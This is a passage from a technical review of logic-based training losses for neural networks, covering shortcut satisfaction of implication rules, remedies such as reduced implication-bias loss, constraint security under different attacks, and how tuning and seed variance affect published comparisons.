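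On CIFAR-10, the revised 2024 comparison used a version of the class-similarity rule from the 2023 grid search. With DL2, accuracy rose from 62.83% to 65.54% and constraint security from 36.96% to 61.69%. DL2 was the only one of eight logics that improved accuracy, but the paper gives no results from repeated runs, so the 2.7-point gain could partly be chance.

The poster also reports an accuracy gain from a rule that adds no knowledge about the labels. On traffic signs with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, fuzzy logic raised accuracy from 94.68% to 95.50% and constraint accuracy from 28.45% to 68.76%. DL2 lost 0.36 points of accuracy and reached a constraint accuracy of 56.46%. The first version of the comparison found no loss of accuracy on MNIST even at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, with a constraint accuracy of 95.42% for DL2. If ε refers to brightness between 0 and 1, the argument about the grey image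 applies, and a network that obeyed this rule everywhere would give the correct digit an average probability of at most 0.11. The result is therefore more likely due to missed violations or a different pixel scale than to a real improvement with no loss of accuracy.

The gains are more convincing when training labels are few. In Nandwani and colleagues' semantic role labelling task, the rules added 3.2 points to the F1 score with 1% of the training data but only 1.2 points with 10%. Mezini and colleagues also used a small λ to bring predicted sequences closer to the real ones on their hospital log with 40% errors, although they had selected the rules using the test data.

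A shortage of good labels does not by itself ensure that a logical loss will improve accuracy much. In their 2023 grid search, Flinkow and colleagues used few Fashion-MNIST images and mislabelled some of them. The class-similarity rule raised prediction accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point, and most of the logics lowered it.

### A drone controller

The 2025 framework is also tested with rules outside image classification, on a neural network that steers a gliding drone modelled on Javan cucumber seeds. The network receives six measurements, including velocity, pitch angle and position, and outputs the position of the drone's centre of mass, which ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The drone should descend in a straight line.

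The four rules apply to boxes in which each input has its own lower and upper limit. A box can be far larger than a ball around a data point. The first rule, for example, covers every allowed velocity and pitch angle as long as the drone is far above the line. Each table entry gives the prediction error as a multiple of the error after training on data alone, followed by constraint security in per cent, except in the data-only column, where the first number is the share of random inputs in the box that satisfy the rule.

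| Rule | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.88 / 34.38 | 1.8× / 98.44 | 1.9× / 98.44 |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 23.44 / 0.00 | 2.9× / 95.31 | 3.0–3.1× / 82.81–85.94 |
| Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast: pitch up | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.4× / 95.31 | 3.2× / 92.19 |
| Close to the line: output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 57.81 / 0.00 | 5.1× / 71.88 | 6.0× / 93.75 |

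The rule that the data already supported reduced accuracy the least, as with the image classifiers. The last rule, which limits how steeply the output can change anywhere near the line, reduced it the most, much as the rule for stable outputs does for images.

Training on data alone gave a typical error of 0.00036, or 3% of the output range. Training with the last rule and fuzzy logic raised the error to 18%. Every satisfaction figure is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests the test covered only 64 situations. Flinkow and colleagues measured the error of individual outputs, so their results do not show how much further from the line the drone would fly.

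## Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

The drone rules apply in fixed regions of the input, so the network cannot change whether a rule applies. But whether a class-similarity rule applies depends on the network's own output. For example, if the network gives "cat" a high probability, it must rate "dog" at least as likely as "frog". The "if" clause is the premise and the rest is the conclusion.

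In logic, an "if A then B" rule holds whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy the rule by making A false. This is called vacuous satisfaction, or shortcut satisfaction. For example, if a rule requires a network to rank "dog" above "frog" whenever it predicts "cat", a network that never predicts "cat" satisfies the rule on every image, even if it never ranks "dog" above "frog".

### Two ways to lower the same loss

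The Reichenbach implication, one of the fuzzy translations in the 2023 grid search, gives "if A then B" the truth value 1 − x + xy, where x is the truth value of the premise and y that of the conclusion. Its derivative is y − 1 with respect to x and x with respect to y, so training can make the rule truer by raising y or lowering x. The specification loss is one minus the truth value, or x(1 − y).

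Let x be the probability of "cat" on an image whose correct label is cat, and hold y at 0.3. The fuzzy comparison gives y this value when, for example, "frog" has a probability of 0.085 and "dog" 0.015. The task loss is −ln x, which pushes x up with a force of 1/x. The weighted rule pushes x down with a force of 0.7λ. The two forces balance at:

x = 1/(0.7λ)

At λ = 1 the balance point is above 1, so x rises to 1 and the rule does no harm. The balance point is 0.71 for λ = 2, 0.29 for λ = 5 and 0.14 for λ = 10. The task loss from suppressing "cat" does not depend on λ, but the penalty the network avoids by doing so grows with λ, so a larger weight makes the shortcut more favorable relative to the alternative.

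The network could satisfy the rule without increasing task loss by giving "dog" and "frog" 0.05 each and leaving "cat" at 0.9. But the rule pushes the conclusion up with a force of λx, which weakens as x falls. At x = 0.9 this force is 0.9λ, more than the force on the premise, but at x = 0.29 it is less than half the force on the premise. Once x starts to fall, training therefore increasingly favours making the premise false.

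Images of other classes make this worse. On a photograph of a truck with x = 0.02, the rule still pushes x down with a force of 0.7λ but pushes the conclusion up with only 0.02λ. The task loss does not counteract the downward push on x, because the label is not cat. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, nine in ten images are not cats.

### Accuracy collapses on CIFAR-10

The class-similarity rule in the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues has one such implication for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a probability of at least 0.1 counts as high. The rule must hold throughout a ball of radius 24/255.

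The last column of the table gives the ratio of the force on the premise to the force on the conclusion at x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, calculated from each logic's formulas. The other figures are percentages.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security | Premise force / conclusion force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 | – |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 | – |
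| Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 | 0 |
| Goguen | 52.50 | 97.65 | 79.65 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 | 1 |
| Yager | 16.59 | 99.47 | 24.60 | 0.7 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 16.05 | 99.21 | 9.54 | 1.4 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 13.93 | 99.38 | 21.79 | premise only |
| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 | 1.4 |

Five networks are only slightly more accurate than a network that gives the same answer for every image, which would be right 10% of the time. Such a network satisfies the whole rule. If it gives "frog" a probability of 1, the premises for the other nine classes are false, and the conclusion for frogs, that "ship" is at least as likely as "truck", holds because both have a probability of 0.

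Satisfaction on random nearby images rose above 99% for all five networks, but only the Łukasiewicz network also withstood the attack. The other four had lower constraint security than the network trained on data alone. This may be because a nearly constant network gives most classes tiny probabilities, and an attack can easily change which of two tiny numbers is larger.

The logics that push hardest toward making the premise false had the lowest accuracy. This does not fully explain the collapse, since Yager and Goguen have similar ratios but very different accuracies.

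DL2 multiplies the amount by which "cat" exceeds 0.1 by the amount by which "frog" exceeds "dog". With "cat" at 0.9 and the other probabilities as above, the loss is 0.8 × 0.07. The force on the conclusion is then 0.8λ, but the force on "cat" is only 0.07λ, which is too weak to overcome the task loss until λ reaches about 16. This may be why DL2 kept its accuracy here.

Because of the threshold in the premise, the shortcut starts on images where the network already doubts the correct class. In the fuzzy logics, "cat is at least 0.1" is fully true for any probability above 0.1, so the rule does not directly push a confident "cat" down. Just below 0.1, the premise's truth value falls steeply. With the Reichenbach loss, λ = 5 and y = 0.3, the rule pushes the probability down there with a force of 17.5, against 10 from the task loss, and the probability settles near 0.02.

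This fits the results of the 2023 grid search, which applied a version of the rule only at the training images. The Łukasiewicz network there lost only 3 points of accuracy with a weight of 6. The later experiment trained on counterexamples, where the network is more likely to assign the correct class a low probability, but it also used GradNorm and a different network.

The 10-epoch warm-up on data alone did not prevent the collapse. The balance point in the Reichenbach example may explain this. It is the only minimum for a given y, so x ends there wherever it starts. A warm-up would prevent the shortcut only if it also taught the network to rank dogs above frogs, and the labels contain no such ranking.

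### Accuracy survives on even and odd digits

Flinkow and colleagues used a two-part rule on MNIST. Under the first part, if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The second part is the same with even and odd swapped. For an image of a 4, the rule is meant to make the network put most of the probability it doesn't give to 4 on other even digits.

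About half of the test images show an even digit, so each premise should be false about half of the time. The two totals add up to 1, so they cannot both reach 0.6, and at least one premise is false for every image. Adding the shares of images on which each premise is false and subtracting 100% therefore gives the share on which both are false, shown in the last column.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | Even premise false | Odd premise false | Both false |
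|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 91.43 | 25.18 | 62.75 | 55.54 | 18.3 |
| DL2 | 91.50 | 72.39 | 16.97 | 90.52 | 7.5 |
| Gödel | 91.66 | 89.47 | 94.45 | 94.96 | 89.4 |
| Goguen | 91.00 | 48.27 | 70.45 | 59.58 | 30.0 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 90.41 | 77.59 | 52.34 | 55.10 | 7.4 |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager and both Reichenbach versions | 90.70–91.10 | 99.57–99.94 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The four logics in the last row have almost perfect constraint security, but their networks give the even digits at least 0.6 on every image, including images of odd digits. (The text of the paper has even and odd the other way round, which contradicts its formula.)

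The network can make a premise false and stay accurate because each premise concerns the total probability of five digits. For example, if the image shows a 7, the network might give "7" a probability of 0.25 and each even digit 0.15. The even total is then 0.75, exactly three times the odd total, so the first part of the rule holds. The second part also holds, because the odd premise is false. The network still reads the digit correctly, since 0.25 is the highest of the ten probabilities, but the cross-entropy for this image is 1.39 instead of close to zero. In the class-similarity rule, each premise concerns a single class, so if the network makes the correct class's premise false, it no longer predicts that class.

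The Gödel network satisfied the rule vacuously in both parts on 89% of images, even though the Gödel implication has zero gradient with respect to its premise. Training can still make the premise false indirectly, because the premise and the conclusion depend on the same ten probabilities.

### Reducing the influence of irrelevant images

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use the term "implication bias" for the tendency to make premises false, and show that it affects most common fuzzy implications. They demonstrate it on four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, in which the blue points are exactly the circles. The training data labelled only the shapes, and the rule was either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". The initial model predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the Reichenbach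 loss it never predicted blue. In one of the two runs it also misclassified labelled shapes.

They attribute this to the many points that are neither blue nor circular. Each has a small loss but still pushes the premise down. Their remedy, the reduced implication-bias loss, gives points with a small loss less influence in one of three ways:

- Drop every loss below a cut-off.
- Square every loss.
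- Square only the losses below the cut-off.

A cat image with x = 0.9 and a truck image with x = 0.02, both with y = 0.3, have losses of 0.63 and 0.014. Both losses push the premise down with a force of 0.7. Squaring the losses changes these forces to 0.88 and 0.02, so the truck image has almost no influence, and a cut-off of 0.05 would remove its influence entirely. For the cat image, the ratio between the forces on the premise and the conclusion stays the same, so the remedy does not remove the shortcut on the images that the rule is about.

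He and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-10 photographs arranged as sums, with each class standing for a digit. They trained the network on a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled sums such as 1 + 5 = 06, with 100 rules of the form "if the first two digits are 1 and 5, the last two are 0 and 6". The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Specification loss | 8 labelled images per class | 1 labelled image per class |
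|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Semantic loss | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Squared | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Cut-off | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Squared below the cut-off | 81.4 | 83.2 |

On unlabelled images, no task loss counteracts the push to make the premise false, which may explain why the plain Reichenbach loss did so badly. But He and colleagues used the same weight, 0.7, for the plain loss and their corrected versions, so a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap between them.

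The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with rules such as "if shark, then fish". With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 23.0% when training on data alone, 22.9% with the plain fuzzy loss and 23.6% with the best corrected loss. He and colleagues point out that knowing an image shows a fish is not enough to identify which fish it is. They also expect implication bias to do little harm when the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

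The cut-off is one more setting to choose. In a test on MNIST sums with an incomplete set of rules, accuracy dropped when the cut-off was below about 0.001 and declined slightly as the cut-off rose above that. He and colleagues also tried turning each implication into an "if and only if" rule. This did not help when some rules were missing, because the two-way version can be false. For example, a network may rate "dog" above "frog" on a photograph of a truck, and the two-way rule would then require it to predict "cat".

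### Letting training choose which side to satisfy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, removed the labels of all sixes from MNIST and added the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". The network can learn sixes from this rule, because an upside-down six looks like a nine. It can also satisfy the rule by not predicting "9" for upside-down sixes. The table shows, in per cent, overall accuracy and how the rule was satisfied for the sixes.

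| Training | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | Premise false | Recognised as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Primal-dual, better of two translations | 89.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

DL2 raised rule satisfaction by 64 points but did not teach the network to recognise any sixes. The primal-dual method of Nandwani and colleagues also satisfied the rule by making its condition false. The method's Lagrange multiplier changes how strongly the rule acts on the network, but not which side of the implication the rule acts on.

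Li and colleagues rewrite "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and give each side a cost that is zero when it holds. The loss is then:

ν · cost(not P) + (1 − ν) · cost(Q)

Training also adjusts ν, which lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, to minimise this loss. For "and", it adjusts the corresponding variables to maximise the loss, so the worst violation dominates.

Suppose that the cost of "not P" has fallen to 0.1 while the cost of Q is still 1. DL2 multiplies the costs, so its gradient gives "not P" a weight of 1 and Q a weight of only 0.1. With ν = 0.5, both weights are 0.5, so the network continues to learn Q. However, the formula does not favour Q. Gradient descent moves ν towards whichever side has the lower cost, so the method depends on Q's cost becoming the lower one in time.

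Their second change replaces the hand-set weight. They treat the specification loss as a noisy measurement whose true value should be zero, and learn the amount of noise, much as uncertainty weighting does. The rule's part of the total loss is:

L_C²/(2σ²) + log σ + log Φ(L_C/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its term appears because a loss cannot be negative. At each step, σ² is set to the average specification loss in the batch, with a minimum of 0.01. The derivative with respect to L_C acts as λ. If every image has the same loss, λ is about 1.3 at L_C = 1, 2.0 at L_C = 0.25 and 8.4 at L_C = 0.01. The method therefore still uses a weight, but a formula sets it and increases it as the network comes closer to satisfying the rule.

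Li and colleagues tested the combination on three other tasks. On handwritten formula recognition, with 2% of the training data labelled and 80% unlabelled, accuracy was 65.1%, versus 62.9% for DL2 and 57.4% for training on data alone. On predicting shortest distances in a graph, the mean squared error was 7.09, versus 14.21 for DL2 and 8.90 for data alone. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 2 to 15 points higher than with data alone across three network designs. Li and colleagues changed the treatment of the connectives and the weighting together, so these experiments do not show how much each contributes.

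### The six-and-nine task in 2026

Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the task with 10,000 training samples, 5 epochs and 10 runs per method in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. The method of Li and colleagues reached 83.5% accuracy but recognised none of the sixes. The rule's premise was false on 96.9% of the sixes, so the network had taken the shortcut.

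The original experiment trained for 60 epochs, apparently on all 60,000 images. If so, its network processed about 70 times as many images as the network in the shorter run, which may have ended before ν could move to the right side. Differences in implementation could also explain the result. In either case, the remedy is less reliable than the original table suggests.

Semantic loss and two systems that combine neural networks with logic programs, DeepProbLog and NeurASP, also recognised none of the sixes. Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, recognised 7.8%. DeepStochLog, which builds on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%, and Takemura and Inoue's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3%.

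The matrix method uses Łukasiewicz logic to combine the conditions of a rule. For the six-and-nine rule, its loss is −ln(1 − max(P − Q, 0)), where P and Q are the truth values of the premise and the conclusion. The gradients with respect to P and Q are equal in size, and both are zero on images where P is no larger than Q. The Łukasiewicz implication also has both properties, but the network trained with it collapsed on CIFAR-10, so they do not guarantee that training avoids the shortcut. Takemura and Inoue credit their method's direct link between each network output and one logical statement, but acknowledge that NeurASP has such a link and still fails.

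The matrix method also did worse when they hid the nines instead of the sixes, recognising only 65.6% of them. DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by taking the premise from the label instead of the network's output. The clothing-and-footwear rule in the 2026 study by the Maynooth group does this, so the network cannot make its premise false. The method cannot be used on unlabelled images, where rules like the one about sixes would be most useful.

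### Checking each premise

A developer can easily detect vacuous satisfaction by counting how often each premise is false, on the same test inputs, in a network trained with the rule and in one trained on data alone. A much higher count in the first network suggests that it learned to satisfy the rule by making the premise false. The comparison is necessary because some premises should usually be false. For example, even a perfect classifier would judge "cat" false for about 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

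A satisfaction score can also leave out the vacuous cases. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) does this for relations that a network learns, with rules such as "if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c". It averages satisfaction only over cases in which the premise is not zero, and reports the share of such cases as coverage. It then compares the score with that of random relations of the same shape. On the implication rules, the learned relations never scored meaningfully higher than the random ones.

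Each premise needs its own count, because an average can hide the problem. On the even-and-odd rule, the average share of false premises was 59% for the network trained on data alone and exactly 50% for the four networks with almost perfect constraint security. A perfect classifier would also average 50%, but in those four networks one premise was always true and the other always false. Counting separately for each label also shows that the error was on the odd digits, since the odd premise was false on every image of a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

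## How far published results depend on tuning

In their 2023 grid search, Flinkow and colleagues warned that a ranking of logics can depend as much on the loss weights as on the logics themselves. With a poorly chosen λ, a logic that should do badly in theory, such as Gödel's, can beat the one that should do best. In their own CIFAR-10 results, the Kleene-Dienes network reached 72.94% constraint accuracy on the class-similarity rule, while the DL2 network reached only 52.21%, although both logics rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B". They thought a poor value of λ was the most likely reason for the gap.

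Other tasks are less sensitive. In *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026), which uses a logical loss to help match papers with their authors, the best λ was 0.8 on one dataset and 0.5 on another. On the first dataset the choice mattered little. The score was 81.11 out of 100 at λ = 0.8 and 80.99 at λ = 0.5 with a different margin in the rule.

*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) adds a fuzzy-logic loss to the training of a language model that picks the right quantifier for a sentence, such as "few" or "most". Accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 51.2% at all five loss weights tested, from 0.1 to 5. Each figure comes from a single run, as the paper acknowledges. The sweep does not include a weight of zero, so the flat result could mean either that any weight works or that the loss hardly affects accuracy.

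### One logic, two experiments

In 2023, the Reichenbach network reached 79.14% prediction accuracy and 80.51% constraint accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class-similarity rule, with λ = 0.8. In the 2024 comparison, which Flinkow and colleagues revised in March 2025, the Reichenbach network's prediction accuracy on a similar rule was 13.06%, because training had made the premises false. GradNorm had replaced the fixed weight by then, but many other things had changed as well:

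| | 2023 grid search | Revised 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | λ = 0.8 | GradNorm |
| Where the rule applies | training images | counterexamples within 24/255 of them |
| Training data | half of the images, 10% mislabelled | no reduction or mislabelling mentioned |
| Epochs | 200 | 50, the first 10 on data alone |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 to 4,096 |
| Rule for dogs | "cat" at least as likely as "truck" | "cat" at least as likely as "bird" |
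| Constant in the fuzzy comparison | 0.05 | none |
| Images for constraint accuracy | the images themselves | random images near them |
| Reported epoch | best product of prediction and constraint accuracy | best product of prediction accuracy and constraint security |
| Accuracy when training on data alone | 79.06% | 62.83% |

The network trained on data alone was 16 points less accurate in the second paper than in the first. Neither the logic nor the weight can explain that drop, so the other changes had a large effect. Compared with data-only training, the Reichenbach loss raised accuracy by 0.1 points in the first experiment and lowered it by 49.8 points in the second.

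Even the small constant in the fuzzy comparison may matter. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues added 0.05 to the denominator of the formula for a ≤ b. Suppose a network gives "frog" a probability of 0.002 and "dog" 0.001. The comparison "frog is at most as likely as dog" then falls short of full truth by 0.001/0.053, or about 0.02, with the constant, and by 0.001/0.003, or about 0.33, without it. The Reichenbach implication pushes the premise down in proportion to λ times this shortfall, so in this example the same λ pushes "cat" down about 18 times as hard without the constant. The other two probabilities are often this tiny when the network confidently recognises a cat.

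Isolating the effect of the weight would require repeating the later experiment with λ = 0.8 or the earlier one with GradNorm. The revised comparison includes neither run.

The ranking of the other logics also changed. The next table gives the product, calculated from the published accuracies, that Flinkow and colleagues used to choose the reported epoch in each experiment.

| Logic | 2023: prediction × constraint accuracy | 2024: prediction accuracy × security |
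|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.667 | 0.181 |
| Goguen | 0.664 | 0.418 |
| Reichenbach | 0.637 | 0.017 |
| Gödel | 0.633 | 0.507 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 0.633 | 0.015 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.575 | 0.030 |
| Yager | 0.569 | 0.041 |
| DL2 | 0.410 | 0.404 |

DL2 ranked last of these eight logics in the 2023 experiment, and Flinkow and colleagues concluded from it that fuzzy logics were the better choice for "if A then B" rules. In the 2024 experiment, DL2 ranked third and was the only logic that improved accuracy.

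On traffic signs, DL2 moved the other way, from the highest product of five logics in 2023 (0.68, against 0.66 to 0.67 for the others) to the lowest in 2024 (0.87, against 0.91 to 0.92). The traffic-sign rule had also changed, from four groups of signs to six.

Other groups' recommendations are no more stable. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) compared three families of fuzzy logic on two tasks and recommended R-Product, which corresponds to Goguen logic in the Maynooth comparisons. In the 2024 Maynooth comparison, Goguen had the second-highest product on the class-similarity rule but the lowest of all eight logics on the rule about even and odd digits.

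### The scoring rule

For their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues chose whichever of the last five epochs had the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint security. All their metrics come from the test set, so they apparently used the test images to choose the epoch too.

On the MNIST rule for stable outputs, the fuzzy network has a higher product of accuracy and security than DL2 (0.851 against 0.751), but a developer who requires at least 92% accuracy would have to choose DL2. DL2 is 1.95 points more accurate and 12.65 points less secure, so it is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than 6.5 points of security for one point of accuracy. The fuzzy network may have passed 92% in another epoch, but the table reports only the epoch with the best product.

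Flinkow and colleagues marked Goguen in bold as the best result in their class-similarity table, but Gödel is better by their stated criterion, with a product of 0.507 against Goguen's 0.418. This may be a slip, or they may have chosen by the product of all three measures, including constraint accuracy, which is highest for the row in bold in every one of their tables.

Gödel's security figure is probably too high, since it exceeds the network's constraint accuracy of 65.08%. If its true security is no higher than that, Gödel's product is at most 0.384, which puts it behind Goguen and DL2.

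Choosing the best epoch also favours logics whose results fluctuate. If a network's product varies randomly from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five independent epochs is about 3.5 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it is only about 0.6 points above. Neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller.

*Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) found that some weighting methods were less stable than others when training networks to outline objects in images under constraints on size and position. Squared penalties and one version of the Lagrangian method produced good outlines, but how well the constraints held tended to vary more from epoch to epoch.

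Tuning on the test set also appears to inflate results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) studies certified training, in which the network learns from an upper bound on its worst-case loss instead of from counterexamples. The researchers repeated their tuning on CIFAR-10, this time choosing settings on a random 20% of the training images held out as a validation set. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

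### The attack

Flinkow and colleagues (2026) searched the same networks for violations, first with an attack built on the logic used in training and then with one built on QLL, and finally ran the verifier on them. The table includes the logic named after Signal Temporal Logic (STL), with its smoothing parameter set to 5. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Rule and training | Prediction accuracy | Security: own attack | Security: QLL attack | Verified |
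|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear: DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
| Clothing and footwear: STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| Clothing and footwear: QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| Correct digit highest: Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Correct digit highest: DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| Correct digit highest: QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |

On the clothing rule, the security of the DL2 networks falls from 99.8% to 61.8% when the attack changes. The verifier proves the rule for only 31.0% of images and runs out of time on another 36.6%, so the rule probably holds for between 31% and 62% of images. On the digit rule, the order of the three logics reverses, with Gödel first under each logic's own attack and last under the other two tests.

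The network a developer would keep also depends on the choice of test. On the clothing rule, accuracy multiplied by security under each logic's own attack is 0.870 for STL, 0.867 for DL2 and 0.839 for QLL. With verified satisfaction in place of security, the products are 0.225 for STL, 0.269 for DL2 and 0.822 for QLL.

A developer who tuned λ for DL2 using DL2's own attack would measure 99.8% satisfaction and conclude that the rule held. They would then probably lower λ to regain some accuracy, even though the rule fails near more than a third of the images.

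The QLL attack is also biased, because the QLL networks were trained against it. This is why their security barely changes between the two columns on the clothing rule. QLL also ranks first on both rules under the verifier, which is an independent check. Where verification takes too long, a fairer attack would combine the searches from all the logics and count an image as secure only if none of them finds a violation.

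The choice of test also affected a theoretical conclusion. A logic has the shadow-lifting property if, when all parts of an "and" are equally true, making any one part truer makes the whole truer. DL2's sum has this property and Gödel's minimum does not. Affeldt and colleagues consider it the most important of the three properties proposed for judging how well a logic suits gradient descent, because it lets training improve a formula gradually.

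In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues measured security with each logic's own attack and found little benefit from shadow-lifting. On traffic signs, Łukasiewicz logic, which lacks the property, did best, and DL2 did worst. In 2026, using verified satisfaction as the main measure, they concluded that their results confirmed the importance of shadow-lifting, but noted that the range of values each loss can take might also explain the results. Shadow-lifting alone is not enough for verified satisfaction. Product logic has the property, but on the digit rule, networks trained with it had 94.3% security under that logic's own attack and no verified images.

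### Differences between runs

The 2024 comparison reports one set of figures per network, without a spread, so a reader cannot tell how much of a difference between logics is due to chance. The 2026 study repeated each training run with five random seeds, which set things such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. On the digit rule, the standard deviation of verified satisfaction across seeds was more than 20 points for both QLL and DL2.

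A difference between two logics' averages is more trustworthy the larger it is relative to its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in those averages. With five runs per logic, a difference less than about 2.3 times its standard error is compatible with chance at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison of verified satisfaction | Difference in points | Difference / standard error |
|---|---|---|
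| Clothing and footwear: QLL (p = 1) against DL2 | 66.4 | 7.7 |
| Correct digit highest: QLL against DL2 | 35.6 | 2.5 |
| Exactly one of two opposite die faces: QLL against data only | 8.5 | 1.6 |

QLL's advantage on the clothing rule is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. The evidence is weaker on the digit rule. DL2's average there seems to depend on a single good run out of five, so a researcher who trained each network once would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing DL2 do as well as QLL's average.

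Reporting only the best run makes this worse. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, researchers in that field ran three seeds and published only the best result. If QLL's results on the digit rule followed a normal distribution, the best of three runs would average about 66%, 20 points above the true mean. For DL2, three new runs would include at least one of the rare good runs about half the time.

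### Tuning each logic or fixing one rule

To compare logics fairly, Flinkow and colleagues (2023) tuned λ separately for each one. This makes sense because the losses have different scales, but the published table doesn't show how hard the tuning was. A logic that works only at λ = 0.8 looks as good as one that works anywhere between 0.1 and 5, although a developer with a new rule would much prefer the second.

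The result also depends on how many loss weights the researchers try. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes earlier work showing that the ranking of optimisation methods can change with the tuning budget, the amount of computation available to find good settings. The 2023 grid search apparently did not give every logic the same budget.

The 2026 study used the gradient-ratio rule with the same ρ for every logic, so no logic could benefit from a more thorough search for its weight. However, this gives only one point on each logic's trade-off curve. On the clothing rule, DL2 lost 0.5 points of accuracy and QLL with p = 1 lost 3.0. DL2 might have satisfied the rule more often at a setting where it also lost 3 points.

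A larger ρ would probably not have closed the gap. By the end of training, DL2's own attack found violations on only 0.2% of test images. If the same was true of the training images, the specification gradient was zero on nearly all of them, regardless of ρ. The limit seems to be DL2's search for counterexamples. Training with the DL2 loss on counterexamples found by the QLL attack would test this directly, but the 2026 study used each logic's loss only with that logic's own attack.

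The fixed rule for λ also leaves other settings free. Flinkow and colleagues tried four values of p for QLL and four values of the corresponding parameter for STL on two of the rules, while DL2 has no such parameter. The table shows verified satisfaction for the rule that a die never shows two opposite faces:

| Parameter | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 ± 18.9 | 77.9 ± 3.9 |
| 2 | 73.8 ± 16.8 | 82.9 ± 7.2 |
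| 5 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| 10 | 71.5 ± 19.4 | 72.1 ± 11.9 |

Each logic is ahead at two of the four values, and most differences are small compared with the variation between runs. STL and QLL have identical results on the rule that the correct class must have a raw score above a threshold, because the rule contains no "and" or "or" for them to translate differently. These results do not support the paper's statement that QLL consistently outperforms every other logic in all its experiments, although QLL is clearly ahead on the clothing rule.

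A third approach would give every logic the same limit instead of the same weight. Ramirez and colleagues argue in general for stating a constraint directly and learning its weight as a multiplier. Researchers could require, for example, 90% security under a common attack and compare the accuracy of the networks that meet it. Setting the same tolerance on each specification loss would not work, because the losses have different units. Fixing the security level would not show how the logics compare at other levels, and the multiplier's step size would still need tuning.

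### Reporting that would settle a dispute

Reporting whole trade-off curves would remove most of the ambiguity. If logic A has higher security than logic B at every level of accuracy, A is better whichever scoring rule a reader prefers. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the accuracy the developer needs. Flinkow and colleagues showed an early version of such a plot in their 2023 talk, with prediction accuracy against constraint accuracy and one point for each value of the weight λ. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell whether a kink in the curve comes from changing λ or from chance.

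Equal tuning budgets require researchers to declare in advance which settings they will search and how many runs each logic gets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* cites a proposal to publish a probability distribution for each setting and draw random values from it. It also notes that, for the Adam optimiser, searching over the ratio of two settings is more efficient than searching over each one separately. With a specification loss, the equivalent would be to search over ρ instead of λ, because ρ does not depend on the scale of the loss.

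The data-only network also needs tuning, for settings such as its learning rate and regularisation. Otherwise part of a logic's apparent gain could come from better tuning. *CTBENCH* gives an idea of how large the effect of tuning can be. For one method with a published certified accuracy of 93.1%, the same settings gave 93.18% in the benchmark's own software, and further tuning raised this to 93.8%. The paper cautions that the effects of tuning and software changes cannot be fully separated.

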